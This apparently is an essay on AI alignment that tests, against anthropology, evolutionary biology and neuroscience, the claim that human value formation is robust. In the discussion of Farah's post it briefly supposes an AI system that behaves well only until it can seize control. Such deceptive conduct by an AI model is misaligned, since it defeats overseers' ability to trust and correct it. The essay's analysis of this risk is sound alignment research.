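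However, countries can have similar averages even if the people within them differ widely. If half the people in each of two countries were altruists and half were egoists, the two averages would be identical. Respondents also rated abstract goals, and someone who calls benevolence very important may only be saying what they think decent people are supposed to say. Most of the samples consisted of teachers and students, who have all been through a school system.

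Anthropologists' records avoid the last problem. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception was from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

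This agreement is impressive but covers little. Curry's team chose the seven behaviours because a theory of morality as cooperation predicted that people would approve of them, and the team did not count it as disagreement when a society's records failed to mention one. The rules also don't specify who belongs to the group or what its members may do to everyone else, so a society that enslaves its neighbours can approve of all seven. One participant in the discussions of shard theory gave slavery and cannibalism as examples of how far human values have diverged under different experiences.

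The evidence for agreement is therefore strongest for loyalty, reciprocity and care within a group, which also have the clearest evolutionary explanations in kin selection and repeated dealings. It is much weaker for how people should treat outsiders. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* similarly mentions both common patterns in values across cultures and the influence of local norms and economic conditions.

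### Success by definition

Even if all humans had the same values, that would not show that value formation had succeeded, because it can only succeed relative to a target. Commenters argued mainly about this point in response to *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a post by Sharmake Farah (Noosphere89). Farah called the values that the human reward system instils "ridiculously reliable", and argued that almost everyone ends up with empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge when wronged, with rare and usually mild exceptions.

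A commenter objected that this was a tautology. We don't observe human values directly, only behaviour. We infer from what most people do what human values are, and then find that most people act on them. To show how little could count as failure, the commenter went through four kinds of trait:

| | Common | Uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Empathy counts as a success | Boundless compassion was never part of the target, so its rarity is no failure |
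| **Bad** | Selfishness and rudeness count as normal human values | Psychopathy counts as a rare exception |

The only remaining evidence of failure would be a trait that was both common and terrible. But a society would not last if most people behaved in ways that were terrible for it, and if the behaviour did no great harm, people would come to see it as normal. The commenter compared the inference to a magician asking you to pick a card, looking at it, and saying it was the one they wanted you to pick.

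Farah replied that the claim was about a mechanism and could be proved wrong. On this account, the genome supplies a weak bias towards certain values, the reward system reinforces behaviour that fits them, and a learning algorithm somewhat like the ones used in AI adjusts the brain. Evidence for each part comes from neuroscience and machine learning, independently of how nicely people behave. The theory would fail if values came out the same without the reward system, or if this kind of learning could not instil values. Farah added that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood the reward system could have predicted empathy within the group, parental instinct and revenge.

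In that last example, the prediction would come before the outcome, as it should, but nobody has made such a prediction from the circuitry. Another commenter on the post thought that the part of the reward system responsible for compassion and following norms might amount to a few hundred lines of code, and pointed out that nobody knows what those lines are. Without knowing them, we have no independent description of what the reward system is "aiming for". The objector also suspected that the imagined anthropologist would do well mainly by predicting that people come to value whatever helps them keep or gain influence.

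Farah also argued that people do not pretend to love their families for 25 years and then murder them. The objector answered that hardly anyone could gain enormous power by doing so, and that some people do commit treachery when it offers them such power. An AI system that behaved well only until it could seize control would pose a different problem, and ordinary human lives provide few tests of it. Farah later admitted being overconfident and retitled the post to disown that version.

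The objection shows that we can't call the shared result correct and conclude from this that the process is good at hitting targets. But it doesn't count against Pope's inference, which starts from how similar people's values are. As the objector acknowledged, people could have varied much more than they do, especially in unusual situations, or have needed much more outside pressure to behave well.

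Avoiding this circularity requires setting the standard before looking at the outcome. A researcher could predict how a given change to the reward circuitry should affect a person's concern for others, then measure that concern in people who have the change. For AI, a more useful standard would be based on what people need from a powerful system. For instance, a study could estimate what share of people would refuse a large private gain at a stranger's expense if they were certain they would never face consequences. That share might be very low, and redefining normal human values would not make it meet the standard.

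### Culture as a second filter

Such tests are rare because people almost always act where others can see them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people, and note that AI systems remain free of these constraints. If they are right, employees, doctors and neighbours behave well because of courts, contracts and gossip as well as what they care about.

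Suppose a person resists a temptation whenever their concern for the victim plus the punishment they expect is greater than the gain. Concern varies among people along a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the gain is 1. Without punishment, half the population resists. With an expected punishment of 2, about 98% do. An observer who saw only their conduct would think these people nearly identical, though their concern for the victim would vary as much as before.

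Over longer periods, culture also affects which societies survive. A society whose members commonly poisoned one another's wells would soon collapse or lose its people to its neighbours. Anthropologists can visit only the societies that survived, which helps to explain why nearly all of them approve of returning favours. Schwartz and Bardi similarly explained the worldwide ranking of values by what a society needs to function. In addition to the configurations that natural selection removes, the failure of societies removes some of the environments that children might have learned from. Children learn their values from surroundings that have already worked for many generations, so the similarity of adult values is poor evidence about what the same brains would learn from untested surroundings.

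This is consistent with twin studies. They usually find that a shared upbringing has little effect on adults, but they compare families within one society. All the twins in a Norwegian study grow up under Norwegian law and mostly attend Norwegian schools, so whatever these do to everyone's values cannot appear as a difference between families. The small effect of upbringing means that it makes little difference which Norwegian household a child grows up in, but the study doesn't measure the effect of growing up in a society that admires theft.

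Economists have come closest to removing the pressure with the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, usually anonymous, player who can't respond. In 2011 Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such studies. Players gave away 28% on average, but about 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away. The stakes are small and an experimenter is usually in the background, so the game is a poor test of what people would do with real power. Still, concern for strangers varies a great deal when nobody can punish people for lacking it, as we would expect if it is a by-product of something else. It would be surprising if a third of parents gave nothing to their own children, though there is no equally good figure for this.

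## Is the robustness of living things produced by selection?

Human bodies develop even more reliably than human values do. Nearly every human embryo grows two eyes and a heart with four chambers, although embryos differ in their genes and develop in slightly different conditions. Biologists have argued for decades about whether selection produced this reliability. They can breed, mutate and simulate the things they disagree about, which gives them an advantage over people who argue about values.

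In the 1940s the geneticist Conrad Waddington introduced *canalization*, the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A small push sends the ball partway up one side, but it rolls back and ends up in the usual place. According to Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, mutations can therefore accumulate without visible effect until a disturbance is large enough to push development out of its valley. Waddington's picture doesn't explain how development became this robust.

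*Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (Libiseller-Egger, Coltman and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations of robustness into adaptive, congruent and intrinsic ones. The adaptive explanation is that selection favoured tolerance of mutations directly. The congruent explanation is that selection favoured tolerance of heat, hunger and other environmental trouble, and tolerance of mutations was a by-product. For example, a cell that makes more of an enzyme than it needs, to get through a cold spell, will also cope better with a mutation that makes the enzyme less efficient. The intrinsic explanation is that complex networks tolerate damage whatever their history, so selection had little to do with it. All three could be partly true.

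The accounts have different implications for value formation. If complex networks are robust by nature, artificial ones may be too, which would support Pope's view. If selection built the robustness, we have no reason to expect it in a newly designed system. The congruent account, which falls between these two, predicts that brains will withstand changes that resemble the hardships our ancestors faced, but gives no particular reason to expect them to withstand anything else.

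### How a population drifts towards tolerant genotypes

One difficulty for the adaptive account is that a gene that masks the harm of mutations helps only those who carry a mutation for it to mask. If one child in 10,000 has a fatal mutation, a gene that masks it completely can save at most one child in 10,000. A gene that helps every child survive a bad winter can save far more. Accordingly, *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) describes selection for tolerance of mutations as weak and indirect.

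*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) showed that tolerance of mutations can rise even without a special gene for it. Genotypes that work equally well form a network, in which two genotypes are neighbours if they differ by a single mutation. Genotypes outside the network leave few or no descendants. A genotype with many neighbours is robust, because many of its possible mutations lead to another genotype that works.

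In a network of five genotypes where a hub is joined to four leaves, the hub has four working neighbours, while each leaf has one, the hub. The plain average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6 working neighbours, which is also the average for a population spread evenly over the five genotypes.

But an even spread doesn't last. Suppose each genotype has ten possible mutations, all equally likely. A mutant child of the hub then has a 40% chance of working, and a mutant child of a leaf only 10%. The hub receives working mutants from all four leaves, whereas each leaf receives them only from the hub, so the hub's share grows. It stops growing when the hub has a third of the population and each leaf has a sixth. The average individual then has

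4 × 1/3 + 1 × 4/6 = 2

working neighbours. Nobody at the hub had more children than anybody at a leaf. The average rose because more of the hub's mutant children survived.

In general, let *A* be a table with a row and a column for each working genotype, containing a 1 where a single mutation connects two genotypes and a 0 everywhere else. Let *p* be the list of the population's shares at each genotype once they have settled. Van Nimwegen and his co-authors derived that

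*A p* = *d p*,

where *d* is the average number of working neighbours per individual. In a connected network, the only solution in which every share is positive has *d* equal to the largest eigenvalue of *A*, which mathematicians call its spectral radius. For a hub with *k* leaves, the spectral radius is √*k*, which gives 2 for four leaves. With 100 leaves, the plain average would still be just under 2, but the evolved average would be 10.

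The formula contains nothing about the genotypes that fail, which matters for the dispute about values. The evolved average would be 2 whether the five working genotypes belonged to a space of a hundred genotypes or a hundred billion. An observer who measured that average would learn something about how the working genotypes connect to one another, but nothing about what fraction of the space is viable.

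Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules of 18 units, which had to fold into a particular shape to reproduce at the normal rate. The network contained 51,028 sequences. Each had 54 possible single mutations, of which 12.0 were harmless on average, and the spectral radius was about 15.7. Populations of 10,000 molecules settled at an average of about 15.7 harmless mutations per molecule, whether they began with an unusually tolerant or fragile sequence. The harmless share of mutations in these populations was therefore 29%, modestly higher than the network average of 22%.

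The effect also requires a large population or a high mutation rate. If the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well below one, all members have the same genotype most of the time, and the population wanders over the network without favouring the hubs. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared only when the product reached about 500. Geneticists often assume about 10,000 breeding individuals for much of human prehistory. With one mutation per gene in 100,000 births, the product is 0.1 for a single gene, but 100 for a trait that depends on a thousand genes. So selection may have made complicated traits such as value formation somewhat more tolerant of mutations, though the model doesn't include sexual reproduction.

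Many researchers repeated the result, but Altenberg (2015) found no general proof of it, so he supplied one in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. His proof requires that each mutation be as likely as its reverse, that genotypes off the network leave no offspring, and that some working genotypes tolerate mutations better than others.

The first condition matters a lot. Suppose that in the five-genotype network a mutation from a leaf leads to the hub only 1% of the time instead of 10%, and mutations from the hub are unchanged. The plain average chance that a mutant child works is now 8.8%. But the hub ends up with only about 14% of the population, and the evolved average is 6.3%, so evolution has made the population less tolerant of mutations than an even spread would be.

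Altenberg also shows that how common a genotype becomes depends on more than its number of working neighbours. In one example, 63 equally fit genotypes lie in a row with a lethal one at the end. All but one of the 63 have only working neighbours, yet the genotypes furthest from the lethal one end up about 20 times as common as the nearest of these. Tolerance can evolve only where a slightly altered version of a working design has a better than random chance of working, so it can't evolve in a model where every mutation replaces the genotype with a random new one. The mathematics also assumes an infinite population, and Altenberg doubts how well this describes whole genomes, which have far more possible variants than any species has members.

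### Tests in yeast, bacteria and simulated networks

Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, compared the adaptive and congruent accounts across more than 5,000 yeast genes. They measured how steady each gene's activity stayed in 35 stressful environments, in strains that each lacked one gene, and in 30 wild strains from Californian vineyards. If tolerance of mutations is a by-product of tolerance of environments, as the congruent account holds, genes that stay steady under stress should also stay steady under genetic change. They did, but the correlations were only 0.26 for the strains missing a gene and 0.13 for the wild strains.

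However, the two measures of genetic steadiness still correlated at 0.15 after the researchers controlled for environmental steadiness. Genes whose proteins interact with many others were also steadier under genetic change, but not clearly steadier under stress. The adaptive account predicts this pattern, because a well-connected protein could buffer mutations in many partners. Proulx and colleagues concluded that congruence could not be the whole explanation and that selection had acted on genetic robustness directly.

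The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation, and the correlations with a protein's position in the network were all around 0.1 or lower. One of the main predictions was that the genes whose sequences selection has preserved most strictly would be steadier across environments, but they were less steady, perhaps because a cell benefits from adjusting important genes to its circumstances. The study also didn't test the intrinsic account, in which a central position in the network might keep a gene steady for purely mechanical reasons.

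The congruent account did worse in the 2020 study of metabolism. Libiseller-Egger and colleagues used computer models of the metabolism of 489 strains of bacteria and fungi. For each strain, they calculated the chance that random disabling mutations would stop growth and counted the carbon sources, such as sugars, it could live on. If tolerance of varied environments brings tolerance of mutations, mutations should be less likely to stop growth in strains that can live on more carbon sources. But the two measures were not correlated within any of the groups they compared. In most of the models of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the chance that mutations would stop growth was about 2.87%, whether the strain could live on 167 carbon sources or 186.

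This is because each extra food added only about three reactions to the network, and these mostly carried the food into the cell. Such reactions don't provide a second route when a reaction inside the cell fails. However, diet is only one kind of environmental tolerance, and the models treat each reaction as either working or broken and ignore regulation. The result counts against the idea that a varied diet makes metabolism robust, but it does not contradict the yeast study, which concerned gene activity under stress.

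Rünneburger and Le Rouzic simulated 5,000 individuals, each with a network of six interacting genes, for 10,000 generations. The number of connections in a network affected its robustness much less than the rate and size of mutations did, which is what one would expect if selection, rather than complexity alone, made the networks robust. They also point out that there is little empirical evidence that tolerance of mutations evolves in real populations, and that many mutations cause serious disease.

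Their simulations also suggest which traits should become robust. When selection favoured an intermediate level of activity, the selected genes stayed sensitive. A typical mutation moved their activity by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for genes in the same network that were free to evolve to any level. But genes selected to be fully on or fully off became extremely robust. This makes sense, because turning up a gene that is already at its maximum does nothing.

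An inborn reward probably varies in strength and works best at an intermediate level. A child who finds company too rewarding may trust the wrong people, and one who finds it too dull may never make allies. If so, selection could have kept the reward near its best strength without making it tolerant of mutations, and genetic differences should make it stronger in some people than in others. Callousness and attachment are heritable, which is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

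Evidence for the intrinsic account comes from models in which each gene is either on or off and follows a rule that depends on other genes. A rule is *canalizing*, in a narrower sense than Waddington's, if one input can determine the outcome by itself. For example, a gene might switch on whenever protein A is present, regardless of proteins B, C and D. Only about 5% of the 65,536 possible rules with four inputs are canalizing, and only about 0.03% of those with five. Yet Kadelka reports that expert-built models of real gene networks consist almost entirely of canalizing rules, and that these rules make networks more stable.

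So real gene networks are not typical of complex networks, which is a problem for the simplest intrinsic account. A better version of that account is that the chemistry of gene regulation produces canalizing rules, for instance because several proteins must often bind together before a gene responds. Kadelka lists this possibility alongside selection for robustness and selection for the capacity to evolve, and considers the question unresolved. The figures may also overstate how common canalizing rules are, because some modellers assume them when they lack the data to infer the real rule.

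Even if the chemical explanation is right, it would not help Pope much, because artificial neural networks don't inherit the chemistry of gene regulation. The intrinsic account supports him only if the robustness comes from something that brains and artificial networks share, such as the way they learn.

### The fruit fly's stripes

Researchers have studied one small gene network in the fruit fly enough to compare its evolved design with millions of designs that did not evolve. The network keeps the boundaries between the embryo's 14 segments sharp. In each repeating unit, one row of cells makes a protein called Wingless, the next row makes one called Engrailed, and the remaining rows make neither. Earlier genes set up this pattern and then switch off, so the network has to maintain it on its own.

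In 2000, George von Dassow and colleagues published a mathematical model of the network with about 50 parameters, such as how fast each protein decays and how tightly it binds. Nobody had measured most of them, so the team tried thousands of random settings. About 0.5% of the settings produced the right pattern, which the team took as a sign that the network was surprisingly robust (Ingolia 2004, *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*).

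A success rate of one in 200 is consistent with high robustness to changes in single parameters, because there were 50 parameters to get right. If each had to fall within an acceptable part of its range, independently of the others, that part would have to cover about 90% of the range on average, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Replacing one parameter of a working setting at random would then usually leave it working, even though choosing all 50 at random would usually fail.

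Ingolia traced the tolerance to feedback. In the model, Wingless promotes its own production directly, and Engrailed does so indirectly, by suppressing a gene whose product would otherwise suppress Engrailed. So a cell that makes either a lot or a little of one of these proteins continues to do so despite small disturbances. This supports the intrinsic account, because a network with such feedback tolerates small changes whether or not it evolved. But the feedback works only if the parameters satisfy certain inequalities. Only about 8% of random settings satisfied all of them, and about 7% of those formed the pattern from the original starting conditions.

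The research itself also involved selection. Von Dassow's team began with the interactions that experiments supported, found that the model could not produce the pattern, and added two more that created the feedback. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it means the 0.5% describes the robustness of a wiring they had already selected for its ability to produce the pattern.

The result also depended on what the network had to do. In a real embryo, cells divide while the stripes stay narrow. Ingolia found no setting at which the original model did this. After he revised the wiring to match newer experiments, 9.6% of random settings produced the initial pattern, but only 1.7% still had it after a cell division, so one realistic requirement removed more than four fifths of the successes. If recognisably human values involve many such requirements, the viable fraction could be very small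 even if each requirement is easy to meet. Ten independent requirements that each removed four fifths of the remaining settings would leave about one in ten million.

These studies varied the settings of one wiring at a time. *Robustness and modular design of the Drosophila segment polarity network* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2006) also varied the wiring. It reduced the network to three components, with 15 possible links among them within and between cells. Each link could be positive, negative or absent, which gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 wirings. It tested each wiring with 100 random settings. Only 156,016 wirings, about 1%, worked for any of the 100, and 37,580 worked for more than a tenth of random settings. Two wirings that resemble the fly's worked for 47% and 36%.

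These figures imply that the viable fraction is below about 0.34% of all combinations of wiring and settings. That would be the share even if all 37,580 tolerant wirings had worked for every setting, and the other working ones for a tenth of settings. The fly-like wirings are therefore at least a hundred times as tolerant as the average wiring.

These figures are consistent because the 36% and 47% apply when one keeps the wiring and changes the settings, while the 0.34% is an upper limit for choosing both at random. A fly's wiring isn't chosen at random, because each embryo inherits one that worked in its parents. If a mutation breaks the wiring, the embryo dies without passing it on. A biologist who studied only living flies would find a tolerant design in all of them and never see the 99% of wirings that failed at all 100 settings. Similarly, an engineer who copied a working brain in detail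 could expect some of its tolerance, but one who designed a learner from scratch could not count on it.

Did selection have to make the fly's wiring tolerant, though? A tolerant wiring is a bigger target for a random search, but there are many more fragile ones. If *Q* is the share of settings for which a wiring works, Ma and colleagues found that the number of wirings falls roughly in proportion to *Q*⁻¹·³⁷. The chance that a search first hits a wiring with a given *Q* is then proportional to

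*Q* × *Q*⁻¹·³⁷ = *Q*⁻⁰·³⁷.

This is largest for small *Q*, and they thought it favoured a fragile initial wiring, which evolution could later have improved.

But their formula favours fragile wirings less than it appears to. If the most tolerant wirings work for about 60% of settings, then over the whole range only about a third of random searches would first succeed with a wiring below *Q* = 0.1. Most would first find one that was already fairly tolerant. This resembles the finding that evolved RNA molecules have shapes that random sequences produce often. The result helps Pope's case, because it means the first working design a search finds is more likely to be tolerant than a typical working design, even if nobody selected it for tolerance.

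Knowledge of the parts also makes the search much easier. All 37,580 tolerant wirings contained three kinds of component: one that keeps Wingless on, one that keeps Engrailed on, and one by which each supports the other in the neighbouring cell. There are 108 ways to combine one component of each kind without conflict, and 44 of them gave a tolerant wiring. Combining the necessary parts therefore succeeded about 41% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for drawing wirings blindly. This gives some support to Pope's remark that engineers need not search blindly for a reward function, although nobody has an equivalent list of parts for human compassion.

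Selection may well have added to the tolerance. Kim and Fernandes (2009), in *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness in a Model*, simulated 2,000 generations of evolution in a detailed version of the fly network. They selected individuals only for the right pattern of stripes, yet tolerance of mutations rose in every type of population. It rose most when individuals had two copies of each gene and reproduced sexually, as humans do. A second copy can compensate for a broken one, and sex combines each gene variant with a new set of others every generation, so the variants that persist are those that work with many others.

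However, each gene in these simulations had a 3% chance of mutating per generation, thousands of times the rate in real animals. Since Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that the mutation rate strongly affects how much tolerance evolves, the gain in real flies was probably slower and smaller. The simulations show that selection for a function can also make it robust, but not how much of the fly's robustness arose this way.

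There are also reasons for caution about the fly-like wirings. The one that worked for 47% of settings includes a link by which Wingless directly promotes its own production. Earlier modellers added this link to make their models work, and no biological evidence supports it. When Ma and colleagues simulated two known mutant flies, none of the settings at which this wiring produced the normal pattern reproduced either mutant. The wiring that worked for 36% of settings has experimental support for every link, and about a third of those settings reproduced both mutants. So the better-supported wiring works for fewer settings, and other wirings worked for more settings than either. The fly uses the same signals for several other jobs, which may have ruled out designs that would have been more robust for this one.

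The model's task is also very simple. It has to keep two stripes in place in a row of eight cells, starting from a fixed pattern and using three components that the researchers already knew to be the relevant ones. Human value formation involves billions of cells and decades of experience. The fly studies show that a highly tolerant design can exist in a space where nearly all designs fail, but they can't establish whether human value formation is such a case.

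### Variation that buffering hides

Uniform outcomes can also hide large differences. Cells contain a protein called Hsp90 that helps many other proteins fold into their proper shapes. When it stopped working well in fruit flies, some strains developed deformed eyes and others deformed wings, according to a review by Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*. The flies already carried the genetic variants responsible, but without visible effect. Biologists call this cryptic genetic variation and have uncovered it in the same way in yeast, plants and worms.

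Many researchers inferred that Hsp90 protects organisms from mutations in general. Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested this by comparing wild yeast strains, where selection had already acted on the mutations, with strains from an experiment in which mutations had built up with little or no selection. Inhibiting Hsp90 made the wild strains more varied, as expected if it protects against mutations in general, but it made the strains with new mutations less varied.

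Hsp90 exaggerated the effects of new mutations more often than it hid them. In wild yeast, selection removes most of the harmful mutations whose effects Hsp90 exaggerates, since these do visible damage, and leaves those whose effects it hides. Switching off Hsp90 there therefore reveals mainly hidden effects, which gives the false impression that Hsp90 makes yeast robust to mutations in general.

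This is the closest biology comes to directly demonstrating the argument against Pope. The researchers had both a filtered and an unfiltered sample, and the two led to opposite conclusions. But the study covers only one protein in one species, and Tawfeeq and colleagues also describe a protein in *E. coli* that helps enzymes tolerate new mutations. Apparent robustness is therefore sometimes real. We can't tell from a filtered sample whether robustness is real, though, and people with ordinary inherited brains are a filtered sample.

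Cryptic variation also shows that robustness has limits. The Mexican tetra is a fish with sighted populations in surface rivers and blind ones in caves. When Nicolas Rohner and colleagues inhibited Hsp90 in surface tetra embryos, some grew up with unusually large eyes and others with unusually small ones. The offspring of small-eyed fish also had small eyes, so the difference was genetic. Cave water is much less salty than surface water, and raising embryos in water with little salt also made eye size more variable. An ordinary change of surroundings was enough to overwhelm the buffering. In a dark cave, where eyes waste energy, selection could then favour the fish with the smallest eyes.

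A simple threshold gives the same result. Suppose development is normal as long as the total disturbance from genes and surroundings stays below 10. People's genes contribute between 1 and 6, and ordinary surroundings contribute up to 3. Everyone then develops normally, and an observer might think that genes made no difference. If new surroundings contribute 5, everyone whose genes contribute 5 or more develops abnormally. The observer could not have learned from the earlier uniformity that there was a limit, or how close some people were to it.

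Such releases aren't always harmful, as the cavefish show, and they aren't limited to Hsp90. Critics of the idea of special buffering genes argue that disrupting almost any gene could expose some hidden differences. So a trait may look uniform because the system that produces it tolerates nearly anything, or because nothing has yet pushed that system beyond the range in which selection tested it.

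Reliable development also doesn't guarantee a stable result. Kadelka describes work on gene networks in which canalizing rules steer cells reliably towards their final states but leave those states close together. A mature cell may then be easier to push into a different state than a cell midway through development. If values behaved similarly, nearly everyone could acquire them under ordinary conditions, yet some people could still lose them under unusual pressure. Nobody has shown that values behave like this, but the fact that children acquire them reliably would not rule it out.

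## Do people acquire ordinary values after changes that evolution could not prepare for?

Selection has already filtered ordinary inherited brains, but a few people grow up with brains or surroundings that it had little chance to screen. Pope relies on two such groups, people born blind and people who have had only one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth. In 2022 he noted that blind people get none of the inborn rewards that work through sight, and that their visual cortex has come to serve other functions. He added that blindness was such a handicap in ancestral conditions that selection could hardly have corrected how blind people form values.

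This is the strongest reply to the selection argument because someone can accept that selection hides fragility and still point to cases where it could not have done so. The reply depends on two premises: that these people have ordinary values, and that selection did not prepare human development for their condition. Pope offered Filan no studies to support the first premise.

### People born blind

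Most of the relevant research concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned adults blind from birth while they listened to stories about people's beliefs, bodily sensations or physical objects. The stories about beliefs activated the same brain regions as in sighted adults, even when a character's belief was based on something the character had seen.

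Children show more of a difference. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) reports brain scans of 17 blind and 114 sighted children. The blind group showed a similar but weaker pattern of activity. The researchers also read 20 short stories to 12 of the blind children and 21 sighted ones, and asked why the characters acted as they did, whether they were lying and whether they deserved blame. Blind children answered 70% correctly and sighted children 80%. This gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included a few sighted children outside the age range of four to twelve, so it may be small or absent.

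Other studies suggest that blind children are delayed but later catch up. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children understood that someone can hold a false belief. Sighted children reached full marks by age eight and blind children by eleven. The study left out children whose blindness came from brain injury or premature birth, but according to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, some researchers find delays mainly in children whose blindness has a neural cause. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports no delay on verbal tasks, but many of the children it tested were old enough to have caught up, and Yang and colleagues note that 21 of the 24 had some sight.

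None of this directly measures values, because someone can understand other people without caring about them. A swindler needs a good theory of mind, and people with psychopathy can know what others feel. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the nearest thing to direct evidence, a small study by Galati and Cattaneo. They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 21 with impaired vision and 20 with normal sight to recall four emotional episodes from daily life. Blind and sighted people reported mostly the same emotions. When blind people recalled disgust, the cause was usually someone's bad behaviour, such as refusing to help them, whereas sighted people mostly recalled unpleasant sights. But when recalling fear, sighted people described danger to someone else about half the time, whereas blind people described only danger to themselves. That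 might indicate less concern for others, though a likelier explanation is that people usually learn of a stranger's danger by seeing it.

Everyday experience with blind people is better evidence than any of these studies. Blind people marry, raise children, and work as teachers and lawyers. If blindness often prevented people from caring about others, their families would have noticed long ago. *Social cognition in the blind brain* notes that educators report some blind children struggle socially and become isolated, but having these difficulties is different from being callous. Pope's first premise is therefore very plausible for blindness, though nobody seems to have tested it properly.

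The second premise is also plausible, but less certain. Population geneticists use a rule of thumb that selection outweighs chance only when a gene variant raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction greater than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding individuals. With 10,000 breeding individuals, the threshold is 0.00005. Suppose that one child in 3,000 was born blind, and that a variant that protected value formation in blind people gave them 10% more offspring. The average benefit to carriers would be 0.1/3,000, or about 0.00003, which is too small for selection to act on reliably. But these inputs are guesses, and a benefit of 20% would put the variant just above the threshold. Selection on blind people was probably weak at best, but this calculation doesn't rule it out.

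Selection may also have prepared people for blindness without acting on blind people. Puppies and kittens are born with their eyes shut and bond with their mothers by warmth, smell and touch. Early mammals were probably active at night. If human attachment evolved from attachment in these early mammals, the rewards that support it had to work in the dark from the start, and a blind baby still receives most of them. This explanation applies the congruent account of robustness to value formation, treating tolerance of one disturbance as a by-product of tolerance of another.

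A blind child also keeps conversation, the input that seems to matter most for understanding other people. Richardson and colleagues contrast blind children with deaf children born to parents who did not know sign language. These deaf children develop theory of mind late, even on tests that involve no language. Deaf adults who never had access to a sign language still do worse on such tests, though they improve as they gain more language. So Pope is right that people can learn about one another from quite different data, but some kinds of data are much harder to replace than others.

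The changes in the brain itself are more impressive. Bedny and Saxe (2012) report in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* that people born blind use "visual" circuits in high-level functions such as language, yet have largely the same concepts as sighted people. It is hard to see how selection could have specified this arrangement for the benefit of the blind. The finding supports shard theory's view that the cortex is general-purpose learning machinery that works with whatever input it receives. Artificial networks may share that property.

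### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) studied four adults who had had this surgery, three of whom had lost the right hemisphere and one the left. All four scored in the average range on a test of perceiving and reasoning about emotions. While they watched a short animated film, each person's remaining hemisphere showed the usual separation between a network that responds to other people's thoughts and one that responds to other people's pain. They made small talk and laughed at the experimenters' jokes. Apart from weakness on one side of the body, their condition could have gone unnoticed in a brief conversation.

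This is remarkable, but it falls short of Pope's description. All four reported some difficulty in everyday social life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals. Only one had surgery in infancy, at three months, while the others had it at 6, 15 and 20. Two of these three had a stroke around birth, which damaged one hemisphere. But the man who had surgery at 20 had no seizures until he was 11, so he presumably formed many of his values with two working hemispheres.

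A larger comparison, *Social perception and ability to evaluate sincerity of speech* (Spezzaferri, Paul and Brown, 2023), found a clearer deficit. Fifteen adults who had the surgery in childhood and 16 who had not watched videotaped scenes. Both groups were equally good at naming basic emotions, but the surgical group was worse at telling whether a speaker was sincere, sarcastic or lying, even when the scene included a clue to the truth.

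Researchers also filtered these patients before testing them. Kliemann and colleagues required normal intelligence and the ability to complete a long set of tests and lie still in a scanner. Spezzaferri and colleagues, who studied sarcasm, required an IQ above 70. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader group. Only about 27% of 296 children scored 70 or higher after surgery to disconnect a hemisphere, and 51% scored below 55. If those scores persisted, nearly three quarters of the children could not have joined the sarcasm study. So the patients who provide the best evidence for robustness have also been through a selection process, though not natural selection.

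The excluded patients did not necessarily fail to form ordinary values. A child with severe intellectual disability may be deeply affectionate. The disability also often comes from the disease rather than from the missing hemisphere. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes a series of operations in which six patients (26%) were too impaired for any social integration, but most of the six had severe problems before surgery. Two other patients finished university. Nobody has published a measure of what most people who have had this surgery care about.

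Where researchers did ask about something close to values, they relied on the patients' own reports. Two of the four adults in the study by Kliemann and colleagues rated themselves as unusually empathic. But *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) found that patients tended to rate their own everyday functioning, including social functioning, above average, while people who knew them reported impairment overall, especially in practical skills. The high self-ratings of empathy could be accurate, but ratings from people who know the patients would help to check them.

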